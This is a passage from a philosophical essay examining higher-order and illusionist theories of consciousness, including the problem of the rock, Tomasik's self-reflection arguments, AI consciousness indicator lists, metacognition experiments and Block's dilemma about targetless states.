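Graziano's account would explain why Maria says she has experience, even if she were wrong. Illusionists such as Daniel Dennett and Keith Frankish think that such an explanation would leave nothing about phenomenal consciousness to explain. Dennett compared consciousness to a computer's desktop, where a folder icon helps people use the machine even though there is no physical folder inside it.

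Philosophy Now's *The Illusion of Illusionism* quotes Frankish's view that people "systematically misrepresent" their experiences, or the objects of those experiences, as having phenomenal properties. *Are Feels Real?* explains that, on his view, perception represents the world, and introspection then misrepresents those perceptions as having special qualities. Illusionists therefore accept that Maria has perceptions and pains, and that these affect what she does, but they deny that these states have a private, ineffable feel that science would have to explain separately.

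On Rosenthal's theory, Maria has an experience even if the mental state she represents herself as being in doesn't exist. An illusionist could accept the same mechanism but conclude only that she wrongly judges that she has such an experience.

The main reply to illusionism is that appearance and reality can't differ for experience. A mirage can look like water when there is no water, but on this view, if Maria seems to be in pain, then she is in pain, because pain just is how it seems. Beghetto (2024), in *The Realist Dilemma*, calls this thesis "No-Gap" and argues that illusionists can resist it. If "Maria seems to be in pain" means that she feels pain, the reply assumes what illusionists deny. If it means that introspection represents her as feeling pain, that representation could be false, like any other. Illusionists can say that introspection detects an ordinary physical property of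 her brain and misrepresents it as a feeling.

Beghetto shows that No-Gap needs an argument, but this doesn't make illusionism likely. In experiments, people have been wrong about why they acted, what they chose, and whether they saw or imagined something. None of these is a case of someone believing that she had an experience when she had none at all. Illusionism requires people to make this much more sweeping mistake all the time.

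Illusionists also need to explain why their own view is so hard to believe, which the philosopher François Kammerer calls the illusion meta-problem. Two lines of equal length can look unequal because of the arrowheads at their ends. They still look unequal after people measure them, but people easily believe that they are equal. Most people can't believe, however, that their pains have no feel. Graziano and Metzinger can explain why both appearances persist, since understanding a model doesn't change it. They still have to explain why people can reject the appearance that the lines are unequal but hardly ever the appearance that pains have a feel.

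A realist can also accept nearly everything Graziano says about the attention schema. Perhaps Maria's brain monitors a real physical state, which is her experience, and misrepresents it as non-physical. People who learned that whales aren't fish didn't conclude that there were no whales. Frankish could answer that a feel with nothing private or ineffable about it is just the ordinary brain state he already accepts. He and the realist would still disagree about pain if the realist thinks that explaining Maria's distress, her avoidance of the cause and her judgement that it hurts leaves out the hurting itself.

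## Why should being represented make a mental state conscious but not a rock?

Maria can represent almost anything, including her desk lamp and her brother's jealousy. Thinking about her lamp doesn't give the lamp experiences, but higher-order theorists hold that when she represents her own perception in the right way, the perception becomes conscious. In 1993 Alvin Goldman asked why perceptions should be different: "A rock does not become conscious when someone has a belief about it." According to Brons (2017), in *The Problem of the Rock and the Grammar of Consciousness*, Leopold Stubenberg later named this the problem of the rock, and Van Gulick called a version with a desk lamp the generality problem.

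With the lamp, the argument goes like this:

1. On higher-order theories, a mental state is conscious if and only if someone has a suitable thought about it or perception of it.
2. If such a thought or perception makes a mental state conscious, it should make anything else conscious too.
3. Maria thinks about her desk lamp and perceives it.
4. So her desk lamp should be conscious.
5. It isn't, so higher-order theories are false.

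Higher-order theorists reject step 2, so they need to say what is special about mental states. The risk, as Weisberg and Rosenthal describe it, is that if awareness makes a state conscious only when some further condition holds, perhaps that condition explains consciousness and the awareness is irrelevant.

### Why not the lamp?

Lycan replied that a lamp is the wrong sort of thing to be conscious, because only mental states can be. This is true, but it only covers which things could become conscious. A similar reply would be enough to explain why a lamp can't become a widow. Only people can be widows, and there is nothing more to being one than having had a spouse who died, even in an accident a thousand miles away. But when Maria's perception of a red light becomes conscious, the light starts to look some way to her, and Lycan's reply doesn't explain why representing the perception would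 have this effect.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on higher-order theories suggests a fuller answer for inner-sense theorists. When Maria looks at a rock, she sees it from one side, and she sees its colour but not its mass. Her perception gives the rock a subjective aspect, and inner sense might do the same for her perception. But the point of view belongs to Maria's perception, not to the rock. By the same reasoning, any subjective aspect that inner sense adds should belong to the higher-order perception, as Brown thinks, and not to the first-order perception that Lycan wanted to explain.

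Rosenthal replied in 1997 that the objection assumes consciousness is intrinsic, meaning that a state has it regardless of its relations to anything else. A lamp's mass is intrinsic, unlike its distance from the door. If consciousness were intrinsic, thinking about a perception could not make it conscious, just as thinking about a lamp cannot make it heavier. But higher-order theorists say consciousness is a relation, so an objector who assumes it is intrinsic has already assumed they are wrong.

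Alex Byrne doubted that the objection depends on assuming that consciousness is intrinsic. He thought the rock problem was more likely to lead people to that belief than to result from it. Byrne seems to be right, because someone can raise the objection while agreeing that consciousness is a relation. Michael Tye, for example, thinks that a perception is conscious because of its relation to the person's beliefs and desires. He can still ask why being the object of a thought should be the relation that matters.

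Gennaro and Van Gulick instead hold that a perception becomes conscious by joining a complex mental state that includes awareness of it. A rock can't be part of a mental state, so they have a principled reason to exclude rocks, but they still have to explain why joining the complex state makes a perception conscious. Gennaro answers in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy that conscious experience requires concepts. Maria consciously sees a blue house as a blue house partly because she applies the concepts "blue" and "house" to the information from her senses. Gennaro treats this as a higher-order thought about her perception, but "blue" and "house" describe the house. If applying them makes her perception conscious, she need not have represented the perception at all.

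Weisberg and Rosenthal add that a higher-order thought has the form "I am in such-and-such a state". Maria can be aware of herself as seeing red, but it is hard to say what being aware of herself as in a rock state would mean. However, she can truthfully think "I am breaking down bilirubin", which her liver does, and this thought doesn't make the liver state conscious. Weisberg and Rosenthal suggest that liver states, unlike mental states, can't trigger awareness in a spontaneous, apparently direct way.

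That is true of livers, but Maria becomes aware of a full bladder quickly and without noticing any inference. She also thinks of it as her own, yet the pressure in it doesn't become conscious. A higher-order theorist can say that the pressure is a bodily state and only her feeling of fullness is a mental one. This brings back Lycan's restriction to mental states, and the question of why being represented would make a mental state conscious but not a bodily one.

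### Two meanings of "conscious"

Lajos Brons argues that the objection depends on an ambiguity in the word "conscious". If Linda is flying a plane, we can say "Linda is flying" or "the plane is flying", but only Linda is the pilot. Similarly, "Jake is conscious" describes someone who can be aware of things, while "Jake's thought about breakfast is conscious" describes something Jake is aware of. Higher-order theorists mean the second when they call a mental state conscious. In that sense, "the lamp is conscious" would mean that someone is aware of the lamp, which is true and harmless. It sounds absurd only because people hear it as saying that the lamp is aware of something.

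Brons concludes that there is no problem of the rock, and he does show that higher-order theorists aren't committed to lamps with minds. But Goldman's question still arises if we ask about Maria instead of the lamp. On higher-order theories, if she is aware of a lamp without being aware of her perception of it, there is nothing it is like for her to see it. If she also becomes aware of the perception, there is something it is like. Maria is the one aware in both cases, so the ambiguity is gone. Why should awareness of a perception give her an experience when awareness of a lamp does not?

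### How could a thought add a feel?

Part of the answer may be that the thought only has to make Maria aware of the redness in her perception of a red light, not create it. Rosenthal and Lycan give separate accounts of sensory qualities such as this redness, and hold that these qualities can occur unconsciously. Still, on their view, Maria's unconscious perception already had this quality on Monday, when there was nothing it was like for her to see the light. On Tuesday she also had the thought, which was itself unconscious, and then there was something it was like for her to see the light.

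Rosenthal's wine-tasting example is meant to show that thoughts have this power. Learning new concepts can clearly change what an experience is like. After a course in classical music, a listener may hear the oboes and clarinets as separate sounds, and a botanist probably sees a forest differently from other people. But "oboe" describes a kind of sound, just as "oaky" describes a wine. The Stanford entry compares learning these concepts to starting to see the duck-rabbit drawing as a rabbit, which reorganises a perception without requiring any thought about the perception.

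Rosenthal would have a better example if the concept could apply only to experience. Suppose an optician teaches a patient the difference between blurred vision and a blurred photograph. If learning this changed what it was like for her to look at a page, but not how she perceived the page, a higher-order concept would have made the difference. But even that would not show that higher-order thoughts are responsible for there being anything it is like at all, since they could change an experience that was already conscious without them.

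Higher-order theorists also reply that critics expect too much of an explanation. They say it need only give good reason to think that having the right higher-order representation is all there is to having an experience, even if we can still imagine a higher-order thought without experience. This standard is reasonable, but first-order theorists appeal to it too, so it gives no reason to think that thoughts about perceptions, rather than something else, make perceptions conscious.

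### One process among many

Perhaps the difference is hard to find because monitoring a perception is much like monitoring a lamp. A brain might recognise a pattern in its own activity in the same way as it recognises a pattern in the lamp's light. In an online essay on which minds matter morally, Tomasik (2014) argues that self-reflection is one algorithm among many in the brain. He expects its steps to look simple up close, much like other brain processing. He quotes Carl Shulman, a researcher who saw no great evidence that the processes which reflect on sensory input differ much in structure from other information processing.

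Tomasik also quotes the psychologist Susan Blackmore, who notes that all brain events involve the same electrical and chemical signals and asks what it could mean for only some of them to produce experience. This argument proves too much, because a chess program and a weather forecast can run on the same chip, using the same basic operations, but only the first plays chess. Shulman's point is harder to answer because it concerns how the processing is organised, not what it is made of.

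Tomasik then imagines removing parts of a self-reflecting brain one at a time and simplifying what is left. The process ends with a short Python program that prints "Does it feel like something to see red?" and works out an answer with a rudimentary self-reflective function. Hardly anyone thinks this program is conscious, but no single removal seems to be the one that would end consciousness. Tomasik concludes that consciousness comes in degrees, which depend on the complexity of the self-reflection and of the mind it reflects on. If he is right that the complexity of the mind matters too, self-reflection can't be the whole explanation.

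Tomasik's argument about the boundary between self and world is weaker. Maria inhales moist air, and light from the clouds sets off activity in her brain, so any boundary between her and the world is partly a matter of convenience. He suggests that if we count a cloud as part of her extended mind, the cloud's movement is a first-order process, her seeing it is second-order, and her thought "I see a cloud" is third-order. Even the early stages of vision would then satisfy a higher-order theory.

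But a state is higher-order because it represents another representation, wherever that representation is. A cloud doesn't represent anything, so Maria's perception of it is first-order even if the cloud is part of her. Tomasik can avoid this only by counting almost anything as representation. He does suggest that we could call any event a higher-order thought about an event that influenced it. A puddle would then be a thought about the rain, although it can't be mistaken about the rain as Maria can. He is more persuasive about boundaries inside the brain, where later stages of vision feed back into earlier ones and it may be unclear which is monitoring which.

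Shulman has a separate reason for not giving reflection special status. Suppose sleeping in a particular place rewards a man's brain in a way he never notices, and he comes to want very much to sleep there. Shulman would not call this desire a mistake just because the man wasn't aware of the reward. He suggests that the processing that shapes behaviour may be what matters, rather than people's reflections on it.

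In conversation notes published by the grant-maker Open Philanthropy (2016), Shulman also imagines a world with booths that pay people to suffer pain and then erase both the memory of it and its effects on their later behaviour. He thinks people there would tend to develop theories on which at least some forgotten pain doesn't matter. Theories on which unnoticed states don't matter could be popular for a similar reason, since the people who invent the theories are also the people who do or don't notice the states.

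Both arguments are about what matters morally, and a higher-order theorist could accept them. An unnoticed reward could be good for someone even if there was nothing it was like to receive it. Tomasik wavers. He admits that the human ability to build a story about oneself as a unified, conscious being is "rather distinctive among physical processes", and he treats self-reflection as one consideration among several.

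### Watching a scan of one's own brain

Tomasik considers someone who sees their own brain light up in a scanner. He thinks there is no fundamental difference between neurons sending signals to each other and a screen sending light to the eyes, because both are information processing.

Suppose that Omar has blindsight. A red light in his blind area affects his visual system, but he says he sees nothing. An imaginary scanner, much faster and more precise than any real one, detects the resulting activity in his visual system and displays the words "You are seeing red". Omar reads the words and concludes that he must be seeing red. A higher-order theorist can deny that this conclusion makes his perception conscious, because Omar knows that he inferred it from the display.

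Now suppose that the words appear too briefly for him to notice. His brain still registers them, and this causes the thought "I am seeing red", which doesn't seem to him to come from any observation or inference. This case is much harder for Rosenthal to exclude, as a comparison with some earlier cases shows:

| What the person is aware of | Is it a mental state? | Does the awareness seem direct? | Does the person represent it as their own? |
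|---|---|---|---|
| A desk lamp in plain view | no | yes | no |
| A liver process, from a blood test | no | no | yes |
| A full bladder | no | yes | yes |
| A brother's jealousy, through a rewired inner scanner | yes | yes | no |
| A wish, from a psychiatrist | yes | no | yes |
| Omar's perception, from the unnoticed display | yes | yes | yes |
| An ordinary conscious perception | yes | yes | yes |

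Omar's case meets the same three conditions as ordinary conscious perception. Rosenthal could say that a brief message would give Omar only a hunch that something red was there, not the thought that he was seeing it. But if Omar did have that thought, Rosenthal's theory implies that he would consciously see red, even though the information left his head and came back through his eyes. Anyone who thinks Omar still sees nothing needs a condition that isn't in the table, such as a more direct causal route or closer integration with the rest of his brain.

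The scanner's display gives Omar one fact, while connections inside a normal brain can carry a great deal of detail in both directions. But engineers could add detail to the display, speed it up and let Omar's responses affect the activity it shows. Each improvement would make the scanner more like an inner monitor, and none would obviously turn it from an outside instrument into a part of his mind. This supports Tomasik's view that the differences are of degree.

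Tomasik also asks whether, when a neuroscientist inspects a fish's brain in enough detail, the fish, or the two of them together, becomes conscious. Rosenthal can say no, because the neuroscientist doesn't represent herself as being in the fish's state. If an implant sent her findings back into the fish's brain, he couldn't give this answer and would have to ask whether the fish could represent the state as its own.

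### Someone for it to happen to

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about artificial intelligence, thinks self-modelling makes the difference between a conscious state and one that isn't. The post *I Really Don’t Understand Eliezer Yudkowsky’s Position on Consciousness* quotes his view that if a system has a reflective model of itself, even a process as simple as adjusting the weights in a neural network will feel like something, because the system then contains "something self-modely enough to feel like there's a thing happening" to it.

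This suggests an answer to Goldman's question. When Maria represents her perception of a lamp, rather than just the lamp, she represents something happening to her, so her representation includes someone to whom the lamp can look some way. But a novel also describes things happening to someone, without giving that character any experiences. So Yudkowsky can't rely only on what a self-model describes. He also has to explain why the model's place in the system it describes makes the described subject real.

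He accepts some surprising consequences. He would be shocked to learn that newborn babies are sentient, though he would still strongly oppose hurting them because he worries about the effects on their later experience. He also takes seriously the possibility that he is conscious only when he wonders whether he is. Tomasik considers a view of this kind the main plausible rival to his own.

The post objects that brains do many other remarkable things, such as combining information from different senses, predicting their inputs and learning from rewards. Its author can't see why Yudkowsky singles out self-modelling as the source of consciousness, and gives that theory about a 15 per cent chance of being right.

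A commenter who defends Yudkowsky says he began by asking a different question, which was what causes people to talk about consciousness. Someone who understands how a watch's gears move its hands can be confident about the mechanism, even if other people have rival theories. The commenter says Yudkowsky is confident in the same way, because he can see much of the algorithm that would make a system say what people say about experience, for the same reasons people say it. But the commenter doesn't give the long list of components that Yudkowsky is supposed to have compiled, so readers can't check it.

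Any explanation of why people talk about something will probably mention their representations of it. An explanation of why people talk about rocks has to mention their representations of rocks, but rocks existed before anyone represented them. So if a self-model explains why people talk about their experiences, it doesn't follow that the self-model creates the experiences.

### Conscious because of what it does

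First-order theorists avoid Goldman's question by explaining experience without any representation of mental states. Dretske thought that a perception is conscious because of what it makes the person aware of. Tye's theory says more about what a conscious state has to be like. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that he calls it PANIC, because a conscious state has content that is:

- **p**oised to affect beliefs and desires;
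- **a**bstract, so that it need not involve any particular object, and someone hallucinating a lamp can have the same experience as someone seeing one;
- **n**on-conceptual, so that a person can experience a shade of red for which she has no concept;
- **i**ntentional **c**ontent, which means that it is about something.

The first condition separates conscious states from unconscious ones. Tye says that experiences "stand ready and available to make a direct impact on beliefs and/or desires". Hunger, for example, immediately makes people want to eat. Early visual processing also represents things, but it occurs too soon to affect beliefs directly, so it has no feel.

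Tye's theory also implies that Omar doesn't consciously see red, whatever he thinks about himself. The unnoticed display changes his beliefs, but his perception of red still has no direct effect on them. To make the perception conscious, a surgeon would have to restore its direct influence on his beliefs, not give him information about it.

Critics object that some experiences, such as pain and anxiety, don't seem to be about anything. Tye replies that pains represent parts of the body, and that emotions often do too, as when sudden jealousy makes someone's stomach sink. This reply works less well for moods, which are harder to locate in the body. Kriegel objects that Tye's theory relies mostly on the requirement that states be "poised", so it doesn't explain consciousness by representation alone. This objection matters if the aim is to explain experience purely by what states represent,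 but not if the aim is only to explain it without self-monitoring.

First-order theorists also face a version of the rock problem. A note on Maria's fridge stands ready to change her beliefs, but nobody thinks it is conscious. Tye can answer that the note isn't a mental state, that it is written in words and that it affects her beliefs only when she reads it. These restrictions exclude the note, but, like Lycan's, they don't explain why a state that satisfies them should feel like anything. The advantage of Tye's theory is that it needs only one representation, rather than the two that Rosenthal's needs.

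### Which condition could make the difference?

Higher-order theorists can say that awareness makes a state conscious only if a further condition is met. Awareness would still matter, just as a spark matters to a fire that also needs oxygen. But the condition must be one under which representing a perception changes something.

Requiring a close causal connection would exclude the psychiatrist and perhaps Omar's scanner. But Maria's bladder has a fairly direct connection to her brain. It is also hard to see why the length of a connection should matter in itself. If the nerves from her eyes were twice as long, she would presumably still see everything, but slightly later. A short route may matter only because it lets the monitor and the perception affect each other quickly.

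First-person content explains why Maria's thinking about her brother's jealousy doesn't make that jealousy a conscious state of hers. It is more useful for identifying who is having an experience than for establishing whether there is one, because Maria can think "I am jealous" when a friend tells her so, without feeling jealous. A simple robot can also label its own readings with a term that always refers to itself.

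Integration seems the most promising of the three. Maria's thoughts about her lamp don't change the lamp, but a perception and a representation of it can change each other when both are active in the same brain. This distinguishes perceptions from rocks without stipulating that only mental states are eligible. However, Weisberg and Rosenthal object that Gennaro has not said what "glue" would hold the two parts of his complex state together. First-order theorists can also appeal to integration, since a brain that combines the colour and shape of a tennis ball has integrated two representations of the ball without representing either of them. A higher-order theorist who relies on integration therefore has to show that connecting a perception to a representation of that perception affects experience in a way that connecting it to beliefs, memories and desires would not.

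## Is self-monitoring enough for consciousness?

It is easy to connect a state to a representation of that state. Programmers do it whenever they write a program that checks its own operation. If such a connection were enough for experience, experience would be much more common than most people think.

### Rey's computer

In *A Reason for Doubting the Existence of Consciousness* (1983), the philosopher Georges Rey imagined a computer that forms beliefs and preferences, acts on them, and has beliefs about its own beliefs. He thought engineers could already build one, but that hardly anyone would call it conscious. He took this as a reason to doubt that people are conscious either, at least in the sense they suppose.

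Lycan treated the argument as a challenge to his inner-sense theory, since an ordinary laptop also monitors its own processing. He saw that the challenge remains even if a laptop has no mental states to monitor. Once engineers had built a machine with real perceptions, adding a monitor would be trivial, and it is hard to believe that so small an addition could give the machine experience. Lycan answered that consciousness comes in degrees, so a machine with one monitor would be conscious, but only very slightly.

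In *Consciousness & the small network argument* (2007), Michael Herzog, Michael Esfeld and Wulfram Gerstner argued that for almost any model of consciousness, someone could design a network of about ten neurons that meets all its criteria. Two neurons might be enough for self-monitoring. Suppose neuron A fires in red light and neuron B fires whenever A does, so that B registers an internal state of the network. A third neuron that fires when B is active without A would detect B's errors. Anyone who thinks monitoring is enough for consciousness must either accept that this network has experiences or admit that their theory leaves something out.

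But a few neurons can also broadcast a signal to one another or feed it back to its source, so the same choice arises for workspace theories and other first-order theories. The argument is a reason to distrust short lists of criteria for consciousness, whether or not they include self-monitoring.

Tomasik makes a similar point with a short Python program. He also imagines a sophisticated self-reflecting algorithm in an otherwise empty mind, with just enough fake input to keep it running. It would not seem nearly as conscious as a brain.

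### Are the extra conditions principled?

Rosenthal can say that neuron B doesn't have a thought. Berger, in *How Things Seem to Higher-Order Thought Theorists*, points out that many states carry information without making anything seem any way to anyone. A state of the retina, for example, carries information about edges. Even some mental states don't affect how things seem, because hoping that something is true doesn't make it seem true. Rosenthal holds that people become aware of things only by sensing them or by thinking of them as present. Thinking about Napoleon doesn't make anyone aware of him, since nobody thinks of him as present.

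Rosenthal bases this condition on how people become aware of ordinary things, so it isn't an ad hoc way to exclude small networks. It rules out neuron B and probably Tomasik's program, but not machines in general. Weisberg and Rosenthal explain mental representation by the role a state plays, and accept that any creature whose states play the right roles has conscious states.

The thought has to be about oneself, but Rosenthal requires very little for this. Berger explains in *Consciousness is Not a Property of States* that it may be enough for the thinker to be disposed to take "I" to refer to whoever is having that very thought. A robot could meet this requirement with a label that always refers to the robot. It is harder to have a concept of seeing, which presumably involves being able to tell seeing from imagining and to use the difference in reasoning.

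Tomasik doubts that a clear line separates judgements from other states. When someone notices a shadowy figure in the dark, part of her brain may send out an alarm before she thinks "I'm afraid", and the alarm could count as that part's judgement. A single neuron's response to tissue damage could count as a very simple judgement. A vague boundary isn't a serious problem by itself, since no exact number of hairs makes someone bald either. But if judgements come in degrees and consciousness depends on them, it is hard to see how consciousness could be all-or-nothing. Rosenthal's answer about the laptop would then be close to Lycan's.

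Requiring a minimum number of neurons would exclude the small network, but it would be much less principled. Nobody has explained why the ten-thousandth neuron should matter if the first ten already meet the theory's conditions.

### Checklists for AI systems

Researchers who assess AI systems avoid relying on any single criterion. In *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Patrick Butlin, Robert Long and colleagues drew up fourteen "indicator properties" from several scientific theories. Four come from higher-order theories:

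- perception that is generative, works partly from the top down, or is noisy;
- metacognitive monitoring that distinguishes reliable perceptual representations from noise;
- a general system for forming beliefs and choosing actions, with a strong tendency to update beliefs in line with that monitoring;
- sparse and smooth coding that produces a "quality space", in which, for example, the representation of red is closer to that of orange than to that of green.

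A fifth comes from Graziano's attention schema theory. It is a predictive model that represents the system's own attention and helps control it.

The higher-order indicators are based more on Lau's theory of perceptual reality monitoring than on Rosenthal's theory. A system could have all four without ever having a thought like "I am seeing red", which Rosenthal's theory requires. That system would be a candidate for consciousness on Lau's theory but not on Rosenthal's, so calling it a candidate "according to higher-order theories" would be misleading. The experiments in which language models detect injected concepts test whether a model notices interference. They don't show that it satisfies the second indicator, which requires telling reliable perceptions from noise.

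Butlin and colleagues assumed for the sake of argument that performing the right computations would be enough for consciousness. They judged that no AI system of the time was a strong candidate, but saw no obvious technical barrier to building one with the indicators. Their later paper, *Identifying indicators of consciousness in AI systems* (2025), also treats the indicators as evidence that should raise or lower confidence that a system is conscious, not as a pass-or-fail test.

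This is a sensible way to use criteria that small machines can meet. Farrell's picture-classifying networks, which predicted their own attention and could switch some of it off, nearly met the attention-schema indicator, yet hardly anyone would call them conscious. Someone who gives Graziano's theory a 10 per cent chance of being right shouldn't, on that ground alone, be much more than 10 per cent confident that such a network is conscious. Even that is too high if the theory requires a richer schema than the indicator describes. The lists can't show whether monitoring is enough for consciousness, because their criteria come from the disputed theories.

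### Detecting errors about unseen things

People may also monitor their own cognition without having the relevant conscious experience. In *Distinct brain mechanisms for conscious versus subliminal error detection* (2013), Lucie Charles and colleagues showed people a digit for an instant, then a pattern that made the digit hard to see. Participants had to decide quickly whether the digit was larger or smaller than 5, then say whether they had seen it and whether they thought they had made a mistake.

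Even when participants said they hadn't seen the digit, they detected their own errors more often than they would have by chance. The brain usually produces an electrical signal about a tenth of a second after a mistake, but this signal appeared only when participants had seen the digit. Charles and colleagues therefore proposed two mechanisms, a conscious one that evaluates a particular response and an unconscious one that statistically estimates how likely the response was to be right.

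In *On the independence of visual awareness and metacognition*, Jachs and colleagues (2015) asked people to judge the tilt of striped patches and to rate how clearly they had seen the stripes and how confident they were. Across three experiments, people judged the tilt much less accurately when they were less aware of the stripes, but their awareness had far less effect on how well their confidence separated right answers from wrong ones.

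If participants in these studies had no experience of the stimulus, some self-monitoring isn't sufficient for experience. But a person who says "not seen" may have had a faint glimpse that she didn't think worth reporting. Megan Peters and Hakwan Lau tested this in *Human observers have optimal introspective access to perceptual processes even for visually masked stimuli* (2015). They asked people to make two judgements and say which they were more confident in, rather than whether they had seen something, so the results didn't depend on how sure someone must be before she says "seen". They found no evidence that people could discriminate a stimulus without awareness of it. So the participants who caught their errors about "unseen" digits may have glimpsed them.

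Rosenthal doesn't need this reply, because he holds that metacognition is "plainly different" from the awareness in his theory. A participant in Charles's experiment might think "I probably got that wrong" because she noticed herself hesitating. She could think this without ever thinking "I am seeing a 7", so Rosenthal's theory gives no reason to expect that she consciously saw the 7.

The results are more awkward for Lau, whose mechanism assesses how reliable perceptual signals are. He can say that judging whether a signal is real differs from judging whether an answer is right, but both judgements seem to depend on the strength of the same signal. An experimenter could refute Rosenthal only by finding people who had the thought "I am seeing a 7" but no experience of a 7. That would be very difficult, because nobody can yet detect such unconscious thoughts without assuming that they accompany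 experience.

### Pain in a dead tooth

Rosenthal's theory also allows a person to represent herself as being in a state that doesn't exist. His example is a dental patient who feels pain during drilling even though the nerves in the tooth have been completely destroyed. Fear, noise and vibration apparently make the patient think he is in pain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on higher-order theories adds that once the dentist stops and explains this, the patient feels only the vibration and hears the sound.

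In *The Use of Compressed Air for Desensitizing Sensitive Dentin*, an old dental text, a speaker describes patients who felt all the pain of a living tooth while a dentist worked on a dead one. The speaker attributes the pain to the noise of the drill and considers it "just as real" even though nothing in the tooth caused it.

On Rosenthal's interpretation, the patient has a targetless higher-order state. The patient thinks "I am in pain" and consciously experiences pain, but has no pain for the thought to be about. Lycan also accepted that such cases are possible. He suggested that morphine might produce one, because some patients who take it say their pain feels the same but they no longer mind it.

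These cases have other possible explanations, though. The dental patient may be vividly imagining pain, or his expectation of pain may cause an ordinary first-order pain in his brain without any signal from the tooth. This would be the reverse of the placebo effect, in which expecting relief reduces pain. In *Clinical and Psychosocial Predisposing Factors Associated With Anaesthesia Failure*, a study of root canal treatment, patients who were at least somewhat afraid beforehand had about 1.5 times the odds of feeling pain during the procedure. That is consistent with fear affecting pain itself, but frightened patients also tend to put off treatment until their teeth are worse, which could account for some of the difference. Morphine might take away only the unpleasant part of a real pain.

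A dead nerve shows only that the tooth sent no pain signal. To show that there was no first-order pain, researchers would have to establish that the patient's brain wasn't representing damage to the tooth at all. Nobody did this with Rosenthal's patients, so the case illustrates the idea of a targetless state but doesn't prove that such states exist.

### Block's dilemma

Even if targetless states never occur, philosophers can ask what higher-order theories imply about them. Weisberg and Rosenthal compare three people who each think "I am seeing red". The first is seeing red, the second is seeing green, and the third isn't seeing anything. If the thought determines what experience is like, all three have the same experience.

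If experience followed the perception instead, the thought would seem to have no work to do. Lau and Brown, in *The Empirical Case for Conscious Experiences without First-Order Representations*, say that this would in a sense mean rejecting the higher-order approach. But saying that it follows the thought leads to a different problem, which Block pressed in 2011 in a paper calling the approach "defunct". Applied to the dental patient, his argument goes roughly like this:

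1. A state is conscious only if its subject is suitably aware of being in it.
2. Having the thought "I am in pain" in the right way is enough to put the patient in a conscious state.
3. The conscious state can't be his pain, because the pain doesn't exist.
4. It can't be the thought either, because he isn't aware of having it.
5. So he isn't in a conscious state, which contradicts step 2.

A higher-order theorist could say that the patient only seems to be in pain, with no real experience involved. But then the theory no longer explains experience. The blog post *phenomenally hot*, which reports on a seminar Block taught, describes his distinction between modest and ambitious higher-order theories. A modest theory explains only what it is for someone to be aware of her own states, and Block does not object to it. An ambitious theory also claims to explain what it is like to be in those states.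 Block's dilemma is that an ambitious theory either contradicts itself or becomes a modest one.

Weisberg (2011) replies that the only incoherence comes from Block's definition of phenomenal consciousness, which excludes functional explanations from the start. But the numbered argument doesn't depend on that definition, because someone who has only ordinary pain in mind can still ask which of the patient's states is the conscious one.

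### Who or what is conscious?

In 2010, Jonah Wilberg avoided the contradiction by rejecting step 2. He thought that a higher-order thought makes a state conscious only if the state exists and the thought describes it at least roughly correctly. On this view, the patient has no conscious pain. If someone is looking at a red apple but represents herself as seeing a green one, she consciously sees an apple but not its colour.

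Wilberg uses the tip-of-the-tongue experience to argue that a thought about one's own mental state must be accurate to produce consciousness. Someone may be aware that she knows who wrote a book without being able to think of the name "Joyce". Her knowledge that it was Joyce isn't conscious, and Wilberg thinks this is because her thought about it leaves out the name. Berger answers that she has a different thought, that she knows the author's name. What she is conscious of matches that thought exactly, so the example doesn't show that accuracy is required.

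Berger also objects that people ordinarily take a sincere report of pain to show that the speaker is consciously in pain, without anyone checking the nerves. On Wilberg's view, the patient who says "That hurts!" is wrong about his tooth and also about whether he is having an experience. That is hard to accept when he is gripping the arms of the chair. Wilberg's view also has an odd implication in the apple case. The woman would insist that the apple looks green to her, but Wilberg has to say that it doesn't consciously look any colour.

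Rosenthal and Weisberg reject step 3. They think a conscious state need not exist, because for a state to be conscious, the person only has to represent herself as being in it. Similarly, Macbeth is in some sense aware of a dagger that doesn't exist. The obvious objection is that something that doesn't exist can't really have properties, including being conscious. People say that Santa Claus is jolly, but he isn't actually jolly, because he doesn't exist.

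Berger makes the point better by arguing that consciousness is a property of the person who has mental states, not of the states themselves. On his view, being in conscious pain means being aware of oneself as being in pain. Just as someone can be aware of a real red apple as green, the patient can be aware of himself as being in a pain that doesn't exist. The patient himself does exist, so there is no need to find a state that is both conscious and real.

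This removes the contradiction and changes the problem of the rock. If Berger is right, representing a perception doesn't change it, just as representing a rock doesn't change the rock. Rosenthal himself wrote in 2005 that higher-order thoughts "don't induce any changes whatever" in their targets. But this doesn't answer Goldman's question if we ask it about Maria instead of the rock.

Berger's answer also makes the first-order state unnecessary, even though the theory seemed to explain experience by a relation between two states. Berger says it is still a higher-order theory, because the remaining state refers to another mental state. Brown instead avoids the contradiction by rejecting step 1 and treating the higher-order state itself as the conscious one.

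Some higher-order theorists prefer to say that targetless states can't occur. Perhaps the brain needs feedback from a perception to sustain a thought about it. Rosenthal (2026) suggests that a theorist who dislikes these cases could stipulate that they never happen. That would block the counterexamples, but it wouldn't explain why the cases never happen. Weisberg and Rosenthal also admit that it would leave open whether the thought alone accounts for consciousness in the normal case.

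### Why would a thought hurt?

Block also raises an objection based on how bad pain is. Pain is distressing and hard to ignore, and people will do a great deal to stop it. There is no obvious reason why the mere thought "I am in pain" should have these features, since one would not expect a thought to have all the powers of the thing it is about.

Rosenthal and Weisberg reply that if it seems to someone that she is in terrible pain, that is enough for her to have a conscious experience of terrible pain. This is consistent with their theory but fits badly with another part of it. Rosenthal thinks that first-order states explain how people function, while higher-order states explain how their minds appear to them. If the patient has only the higher-order state, it should seem to him that he is in agony, but he should have none of the reactions that first-order pain normally causes, which is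 very hard to imagine.

A defender could say that thoughts often have powerful effects. A mother who wrongly believes her child is missing feels terrible. But her belief has this effect by causing real distress, which is a first-order state. The dental patient's case may be similar. His fear and the vibration in his jaw are both real. If he mistakes them for pain, his fear could explain why the experience is so unpleasant, and his thought could explain why it seems to be in his tooth.

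This is close to Rosenthal's account of how the mistake arises, and he has said that the difference between a missing target and a badly misdescribed one is largely arbitrary. But it weakens the case for sufficiency, because the patient's thought gives him an awful experience only together with an awful first-order state. A better test would be someone who was calm and had no first-order pain, but was still in agony. Neither the dental cases nor the morphine cases are like that. The morphine patients say they are in pain but don't mind, which is closer to what Block would predict.

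### Monitoring with nobody home

Some philosophers think they can show, without any real cases, that self-monitoring isn't enough for consciousness. They imagine a twin of Maria who has the same perceptions and higher-order thoughts, produced in the same way, but no experience. David Chalmers and others think people can conceive of such a twin without contradiction. If so, they argue, higher-order representation can't fully explain experience.

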